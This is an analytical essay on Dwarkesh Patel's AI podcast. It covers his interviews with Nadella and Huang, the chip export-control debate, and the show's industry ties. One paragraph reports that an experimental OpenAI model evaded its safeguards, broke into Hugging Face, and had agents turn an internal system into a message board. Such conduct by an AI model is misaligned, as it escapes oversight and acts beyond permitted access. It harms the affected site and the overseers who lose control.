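Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel in February 2025 that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking." The real benchmark, he said in Patel's *Satya Nadella*, was "the world growing at 10%." At that rate the world economy would double in about seven years, which would be hard to miss. (He also mentioned 7%, and 5% for rich countries after inflation, so the threshold is looser than the slogan.)

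The test suited Microsoft, whose license to OpenAI's technology covered only what OpenAI built before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so Nadella had a commercial reason to play down self-declared milestones, whatever he thought of them. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

Patel asked Nadella why Microsoft was spending $80 billion on infrastructure and not $800 billion, when 10% growth in a $100 trillion economy would add $10 trillion a year. Nadella said that supply has to match demand eventually, and that he watched what customers paid to run models. Patel thought this contradicted Microsoft's decision to back OpenAI in 2019, before there was a product to sell, and noted that investors had built railways before selling tickets. "There was a lot of money lost," Nadella replied.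 He expected AI companies to overbuild too, and was thrilled that he would be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028, when the overbuilding would push prices down.

Microsoft was already leasing capacity by November 2025, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Satya Nadella for the second time. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks chips and data centers, joined the questioning and brought his own figures. Microsoft had given up several sites in late 2024, which competitors then took, and SemiAnalysis had cut its forecast of the company's 2028 capacity from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about 9.5.

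Nadella said Microsoft hadn't wanted to be "a hoster for one company," meaning OpenAI. Dylan Patel asked why it hadn't built the sites anyway and used them for its own products. Nadella answered that European rules require some computing to stay in Europe, so capacity in Texas can't serve every customer. He added that Nvidia was releasing new chips so quickly that a company building everything at once would be stuck with one generation for four or five years. Dylan Patel asked how this fitted with several deals Microsoft had just made to rent computing from smaller firms. Nadella said Microsoft would rent "where we don't have capacity but we need capacity."

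In February Nadella had looked forward to renting capacity because he expected other companies to build too much, but by November he was renting because Microsoft had too little. The reasons for the pause may still be good, but Microsoft seems to have underestimated demand, and SemiAnalysis called it a "fumble." Microsoft has since spent more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) put the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at about $170 billion, twice the figure Patel questioned. That is far short of a tenfold increase, which fits the caution Nadella had described.

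Nadella was unusually specific about OpenAI. He said Microsoft could use OpenAI's models for seven more years and also had rights to its chip designs. When Dylan Patel asked how much, he said, "All of it." Patel asked why, in that case, Microsoft's own model ranked only 36th on Chatbot Arena. Nadella said he didn't want to spend computing power duplicating what he already had. Asked what would happen after the seven years, he mostly listed the people he had hired.

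Patel's best question was about continual learning. He asked Nadella to suppose that one company's model works in every industry and pools what all its copies learn. Nadella agreed that this would be "game set match," conceding that his strategy would fail in that case, but he argued that it wasn't happening because customers in coding already used several models. He was also frank about the enormous revenue forecasts of AI labs, including OpenAI, in which Microsoft owned a large stake. He said labs trying to raise money "have to put some numbers out there."

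### Huang on chips

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that AI runs on. In Patel's *Jensen Huang*, from April 2026, the two argue about China for about 37 minutes, which drew nearly all the attention. Huang gives his most candid answer in the calmer hour before the argument.

Patel asked why Anthropic had just agreed to use several gigawatts of Google's TPU chips if Nvidia's chips were the best value. Huang first replied that Anthropic was "a unique instance, not a trend." Patel suggested that a rival chip can be quite a lot worse and still worth buying, because Nvidia keeps about 70% of the price as margin. Huang replied that the makers of custom chips keep about 65%. A chip that costs $30 to make sells for $100 at a 70% margin and about $86 at 65%, so the customer saves only about 14% if the two chips cost the same to make and do the same work.

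Huang then returned to the original question. He said Google and Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic early on, and Anthropic used their chips in return. Nvidia hadn't been in a position to do the same, and he hadn't understood that no venture capitalist would put up so much. "That was my miss," he said, taking part of the blame for the lost business.

Elsewhere, Huang said that manufacturers could expand production of the most advanced chipmaking machines within two or three years if they saw the demand. Despite a week of preparation, Patel couldn't judge whether this was right. He said other guests had told him the opposite, and that he didn't have "the technical knowledge to adjudicate."

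### The argument over China

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Huang had called this policy "a failure" the previous May, soon after Nvidia wrote down $5.5 billion of inventory because of it. He had therefore taken this position before, and his company stood to profit from it. Patel said he wasn't sure what he thought, but liked to play devil's advocate, and had argued the other side with Amodei.

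Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including one that was 27 years old. He asked whether it would threaten the United States if China had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies.

Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity" that China already had. China also had cheap energy, a huge chip industry and half the world's AI researchers. He thought the safest course was for American and Chinese researchers to talk about what not to use AI for, and for developers everywhere to build on American technology. (Governments later took up the first idea. Axios reported the plan in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, in September 2026.)

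Patel said that by some estimates China could produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States, because it can't buy the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. He argued that China would eventually build a model like Mythos, but that American labs would do so first, giving companies time to fix their software. He said the number of copies also mattered, since a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

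Huang said China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because it had power to spare. When Patel pointed out that Huawei's chip had a third to half the performance of an Nvidia chip, Huang replied, "They use twice as many."

Huang feared that Chinese developers, cut off from Nvidia, would tune their models for Huawei's chips. Those models are free to download, so countries across Asia, Africa and the Middle East might adopt them and buy Huawei's hardware to run them. Patel doubted that anyone would be locked in, since Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip. Huang said switching takes a lot of work. He told Patel, "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser," when Patel added that selling cars and phones to China hadn't secured that market for Tesla or Apple.

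Patel then noted an apparent contradiction in Huang's claims that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were better and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang saw no conflict, saying that people take the only option they have when there isn't a better one. Patel replied that better chips would let China train better models. Huang said Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, and added, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

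That was the closest Huang came to conceding the point. When Patel asked him directly to acknowledge a potential downside, he replied with the downside of giving up the world's second-largest market. His most technical argument may have helped Patel's case. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips were 50 times better than the previous generation, though the transistors had improved by only about 75%. By those figures, design and software account for a factor of nearly 30. That shows that China's older factories matter less than Patel assumed, but it also suggests that a Chinese lab would gain a great deal from buying Nvidia's designs.

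Patel also left some of Huang's points unanswered. Huang asked him to accept that any extra sale benefits American industry, and Patel wouldn't. He later asked to set the benefits aside while they discussed the drawbacks, but never weighed the two against each other. He had no reply when Huang said that similar policies had destroyed the American telecommunications equipment industry.

Zuckerberg, who buys Nvidia's chips and doesn't sell any, had told Patel a year earlier that the export controls were "clearly working in a way," because DeepSeek had to spend its time getting more out of restricted chips. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best downloadable models, most of them Chinese, trailed by about half a year on cyber. That head start is long enough to fix a lot of software, but it is still unclear how much of it is due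 to export controls.

### Whether the heat helped

The clip of the "loser" line spread fastest. Futurism reproduced a popular post saying Huang had "nearly lost his composure," though the same post praised his patience. Tom's Hardware took its headline, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'nearly lost his composure'*, from that post but explained that Patel was playing devil's advocate. In the full exchange, Patel offers to change the subject moments later and Huang declines: "You don't have to move on. I'm enjoying it."

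The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, wrote that Huang "evaded time and again," but that he had to keep Washington, Beijing and his shareholders happy at once. He thought this kept Huang from openly making his best argument, that exporting American chips helps spread American values through AI. Kantrowitz also noted that the remark about Mythos hurt Nvidia because it implied that a leading lab could do without its chips. Daniel Miessler (2026), in *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, accepted Huang's point about keeping China dependent on American technology but thought he had refused to hear Patel's. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, called the episode excellent and concluded that export controls were holding back Chinese AI.

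The conflict drew out some reasoning. Without it, Huang probably would not have said "So what?", which shows that he considers the extra computing power an acceptable downside. But after the first ten minutes both men were mostly repeating themselves, and the admission about Anthropic came when nobody was angry. Nadella never raised his voice and explained more of his decisions than Huang did.

Patel's questioning worked in both interviews when he raised a fact the guest had to explain, such as Anthropic's deal with Google or Microsoft's sudden leases. But when he asked how many chips Huawei had shipped and Huang said, "A ton. Millions," Patel had no figure to challenge him with.

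## Praise, criticism and the show's ties to the AI industry

Most of the praise for Patel is about his preparation. When TIME named him one of the most influential people in AI in 2024, it called his podcast one of the most deeply researched on the subject and vital listening for people who work on the technology. The next spring, The Economist described him as Silicon Valley's favourite podcaster. In a long New York Times profile by Benjamin Wallace in April 2026, Caplan recalls that in the podcast's first episode Patel didn't just ask what everyone else asked: "He had his own close-reading questions." Caplan reproduced the passage in *My Dwarkesh Story*. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave Patel an interview in 2024 partly because he thought Patel did better work than more famous podcasters who cover AI.

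Many of these admirers know Patel personally. TIME reported compliments from Jeff Bezos and from Zuckerberg, who had been a guest five months earlier. Caplan is a friend. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!* (2026) called the Times profile excellent, and Tyler Cowen, who co-writes that blog, once gave Patel a grant. Guests are better placed to judge how carefully Patel has read their work than whether he should have been harder on them.

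### What trust buys and what it costs

*Between Hype and History*, an early 2026 review in American Affairs of *The Scaling Era*, gives a different reason for praise. Patel and Gavin Leech made the book from the interviews, and Stripe Press published it in 2025. It arranges excerpts by topic, so Amodei's admission that nobody knows why scaling works comes just before a more mathematical answer from his co-founder Jared Kaplan, whose interview Patel had never released. Definitions in the margins supply the explanations that Patel prefers not to give on air.

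The reviewer argues that Patel rarely brings up hot-button issues, even with founders who are in the news, and that this has earned enough trust for guests "to think out loud." That is plausible, because an executive who expects questions about chips and training rather than hostile ones has less need to prepare safe answers and can risk a half-formed thought. Huang admitted in such a conversation that he had misjudged Anthropic's need for money. Trust also brings guests back. Amodei, Sutskever, Zuckerberg and Nadella have each appeared twice, so people can compare what they said in each interview.

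But if guests relax because they expect Patel to avoid certain subjects, they will be candid mainly when it carries little risk for them. The subjects they would most like to avoid, such as harm to users, are often the ones the public most needs to hear about. Patel barely challenged Zuckerberg's remarks on AI companions, for example. The reviewer's description doesn't always fit, though. Patel asked Zuckerberg about a legal settlement with President Trump, and he argued with Huang about China for more than half an hour.

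Patel may also leave out some questions because they interest him less. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental model had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Lawmakers from both parties called for investigations. Patel recorded a monologue about the technical details, including how the agents had turned an internal system into a message board, which he compared to Philip II of Macedon assembling the army that his son Alexander led into Persia. He had no guest to offend, so tact can't explain why he passed over the legal questions. Columbia Journalism Review described his general attitude to the technology as "wide-eyed wonder" and cited the monologue as an example of the insular way AI podcasts treat public alarm.

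The charge that shows like Patel's are too friendly to technology leaders predates most of his best-known interviews. TIME reported it in 2024, but linked to a Bloomberg newsletter about another podcaster, Lex Fridman. After Patel's interview with Huang and his second with Amodei, the charge is hard to sustain against him in general. A narrower version is stronger. Patel presses guests on whether their claims are true and consistent, but much less on who is responsible when their products hurt someone. A chief executive can therefore seem thoughtful throughout a two-hour interview without being asked about that responsibility.

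### A community talking to itself

The American Affairs reviewer also points out that *The Scaling Era* leaves out Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks large language models are a dead end. It leaves out Gary Marcus too, a longtime critic who argues that scaling will hit fundamental limits. "This is a community talking to itself," the reviewer writes, but adds that there is tremendous value in listening in.

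Patel has a good answer to the reviewer's criticism on technical opinion. The book does contain some dissent. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI test of reasoning, questions whether the models of the time were really intelligent, and Cowen explains why he expects bottlenecks to prevent explosive economic growth. After finishing the book, Patel interviewed Sutton, who argued that language models are a dead end, the view the reviewer had wanted to hear from LeCun. Progress since then has also been closer to what most of the book's contributors expected than to what Marcus expected.

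The reviewer had anticipated part of it, replying that Sutton and Karpathy dispute only whether AI will bring the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, within years or will "merely be a trillion-dollar industry." Patel's description of himself supports the reviewer's point. In May 2026 he told the podcast TRIGGERnometry that among Silicon Valley people he had been a skeptic, meaning he thought the singularity would take five or ten years.

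His debates from the autumn of 2026 had a similarly narrow range of guests. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) brought together John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. (Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI.) Patel chose people at what he called "openish companies" because he wanted details of what was happening at the frontier. That is a sensible response to the secrecy he had complained about a year earlier, but it doesn't bring in anyone from outside the field.

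In November he recorded a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Patel (2026) wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had expected more disagreement. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Both thought this was not a huge difference, because society needs a plan either way. They are right about that, but even the skeptic in the debate gave a roughly 20% chance to an event that many people outside San Francisco would consider science fiction.

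The reviewer reads such disagreement as a sign of sincerity, since mere hype would have been more uniform. In *The Scaling Era*, the guests' dates for AGI range from 2025 to 2040, and some guests refused to give one. This is weak evidence, because people can disagree about when something will happen and still share a mistaken belief that it will. But it does count against the idea that the guests were all repeating one sales pitch.

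A more serious omission is people who don't build AI at all. The reviewer contrasts Patel with Studs Terkel, who recorded the lives of steelworkers, and notes that oral history usually records people who don't hold power. Their absence matters even for the questions Patel cares about most, such as why companies take so long to get value from AI, which he and Amodei discussed for much of their second interview. Someone who had tried to introduce AI in a hospital or an insurance office would have known things about the delay that neither of them did.

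### How much policy?

The reviewer found that *The Scaling Era* had little to offer policymakers and never discussed export controls or whether federal law should override state AI laws. That criticism is fair to the book but was never quite true of the podcast. In 2024, Patel and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, spent almost two hours of an interview lasting about four and a half hours on China, espionage and whether governments or companies should lead AI development. Patel and Amodei also discussed state AI laws in February 2026, the month the review came out.

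The criticism has become weaker since. Besides the argument with Huang over chip exports, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed a pause and a global treaty, and Patel's summary of their views was that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it will need such a treaty. Patel (2026), in *Dylan Patel*, asked whether anything could counter the forces concentrating AI in a few companies, and whether more than $10 trillion of spending on it by 2030 could set off a sovereign debt crisis. (The two Patels are not related, though the host calls Dylan his twin brother.)

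Patel is good at questions about grand strategy, such as how many chips each country has and how many months one leads another, partly because they resemble his technical questions. He shows less interest in the ordinary work of government, such as deciding what penalty a company should face if its model breaks into someone else's computers.

### Friends, investments and sponsors

The reviewer says that Patel has never worked for an AI lab and that this frees him from financial conflicts of interest, but an employer is only one source of such conflicts.

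Patel's early backers are the least important of the show's ties to the AI industry. None of those named by the New York Times ran an AI lab, and the show was hardly about AI then. According to the Times, the former hedge fund manager Steve Kuhn offered to invest in the podcast for equity when Patel was still a student. Varanasi, who sent Patel $10,000, runs a company that builds computer networks.

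Patel's disclosed investment in MatX is more relevant. MatX designs AI chips, and its chief executive, Reiner Pope, has given a blackboard lecture on chip design on the podcast. Patel suggested to Huang that Nvidia's margins make a rival's chip worth buying, and MatX gains if customers come to think so. If Patel already owned the stake, he was asking about a market in which he had money. He has reason to disclose the stake whenever he discusses Nvidia. But the stake isn't evidence that his question was unfair, because a host with no investments should have asked it too after Anthropic's deal with Google.

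Famous guests also bring Patel money, though he says they do little for his audience. He has said he first realized the podcast could be a lasting business when he was selling advertising for a Zuckerberg episode and saw that he could afford a full-time editor. He therefore risks losing income if he annoys chief executives.

In August and September 2026 his sponsors included Grok Bot, an AI agent made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had been a guest earlier that year. The August episode with Dylan Patel shows little sign of favorable coverage in return. Its title, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, is a bleak forecast for xAI. Some other shows have much closer ties to the industry. OpenAI bought the daily technology show TBPN in the spring of 2026, for more than $100 million according to Columbia Journalism Review. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz,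 which has committed billions of dollars to AI startups, produces its own podcast.

Patel's friendships probably shape the show more than his sponsors do. In March 2025 he recorded a question-and-answer episode to launch the digital edition of his book. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both Anthropic researchers by then, read out the questions. Patel told them that they shared a group chat and often met in person. He also said, surely exaggerating, that everything on the podcast came from them and a few others "feeding me ideas and nudges," and that people underrate this about the show.

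The same episode shows how such a friendship works. Patel had once asked Amodei why models that have memorized so much of human knowledge don't discover connections between fields. Don Swanson, for example, noticed that the effects of magnesium deficiency resemble what happens in a migraine, which suggested a treatment. When the question came up again, Patel said he felt "a little shy" about offering an answer in front of the two researchers, but he told them he knew of no case of a language model doing what Swanson did. Douglas replied that learning to predict text gives a model broad knowledge but not necessarily research skills, and that the model would need reinforcement learning on something closer to discovery.

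Patel got a better explanation than most journalists could have, and he kept his objection. The drawback of having friends at one company is harder to see, because they affect which problems seem important. Anthropic's concerns are visible in the Huang interview, where Patel began with Anthropic's Mythos model and defended the export controls that Amodei supports. But Mythos was major news at the time, and Patel had argued the opposite side with Amodei. He also pressed Amodei at length about Anthropic's spending, which a host trying to protect his friends' employer would avoid.

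Patel's friendship with Aschenbrenner is the tie that most plausibly changed an episode. Patel introduced him in the interview as "my friend", and Fortune (2026) reported that the two had shared an office. Fortune (2025) reported that Douglas was a friend and former roommate of Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm, Situational Awareness, and he and Patel spent about eleven minutes of the episode on its launch. He predicted that the firm would understand AI far better than New York's money managers, adding, "We're definitely going to do great on investing."

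PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* lists the main investors in Aschenbrenner's fund as Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The Collisons founded Stripe, whose publishing arm later released Patel's book, and Patrick Collison and Friedman have both been guests. The fund grew enormously, then lost 67% in July 2026, though Aschenbrenner told investors it was still up 80% for the year. The sales that followed included its Anthropic stake, which it sold at a 20% discount (Dina, 2026).

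Patel was open about the friendship, and Aschenbrenner's long essay on AGI was famous enough that other hosts would have wanted him too. A host who didn't know him would have been less likely to spend eleven minutes on his new fund, so the friendship may have added a subject that was good publicity for Aschenbrenner. It is less plausible that any of Patel's known ties led him to drop a hard question.

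### The host's own forecasts

Patel's opinions have a more visible effect on his questions than his ties do. In June 2025 he published an essay arguing that AGI was not about to arrive, because models couldn't learn on the job. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get them to help with podcast work such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips. Their first attempts were passable, but he couldn't teach them to improve as he would teach an employee. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing better instructions for the next. He expected AI to learn on the job as easily as people do by around 2032.

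Several of his best questions over the next eight months came from this essay, including one to Nadella about pooled learning and one to Amodei about video editors. Both men gave concrete answers because Patel had tried the job himself and knew where the models failed.

His export-control questions are harder to interpret. The American Affairs reviewer notes that Patel had argued in his own writing that the controls serve both national security and safety. He may have become less certain by the time he told Huang he was playing devil's advocate. But listeners who thought he was neutral would have underestimated how familiar he was with the case for the controls.

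By September 2026, Patel was reading advertisements that were relevant to his own thesis. In the notes to the debate on recursive self-improvement, he wrote that his team used Grok Bot "as a producer": when an editor posted a rough cut, it opened the transcript and matched his notes to the right moments. In 2025, he had found models unable to learn similar work. He may well be right that they have improved, since other evidence also suggests it. But a paid endorsement is a poor place to report that improvement, especially alongside a debate about how soon AI will be able to do AI researchers' jobs.

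Patel announced his change of mind that November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Now he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, which anyone can check. He also credited three months of debates "on and off the podcast." His choice of guests matters most here, because he learns from them, and nearly all the people he was debating already took fast progress seriously.

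Patel's questions had begun to change before the announcement. In February, Amodei had to defend the idea that AI would soon learn an ordinary job. In September, in *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) asked the OpenAI researcher what recent results in mathematics implied about automating AI research, and how anyone would know that models were aligned before letting them improve themselves. Those questions are urgent if Patel's new forecast is right, but a guest who shares it can now spend two hours on its consequences without having to defend it the way Amodei did.
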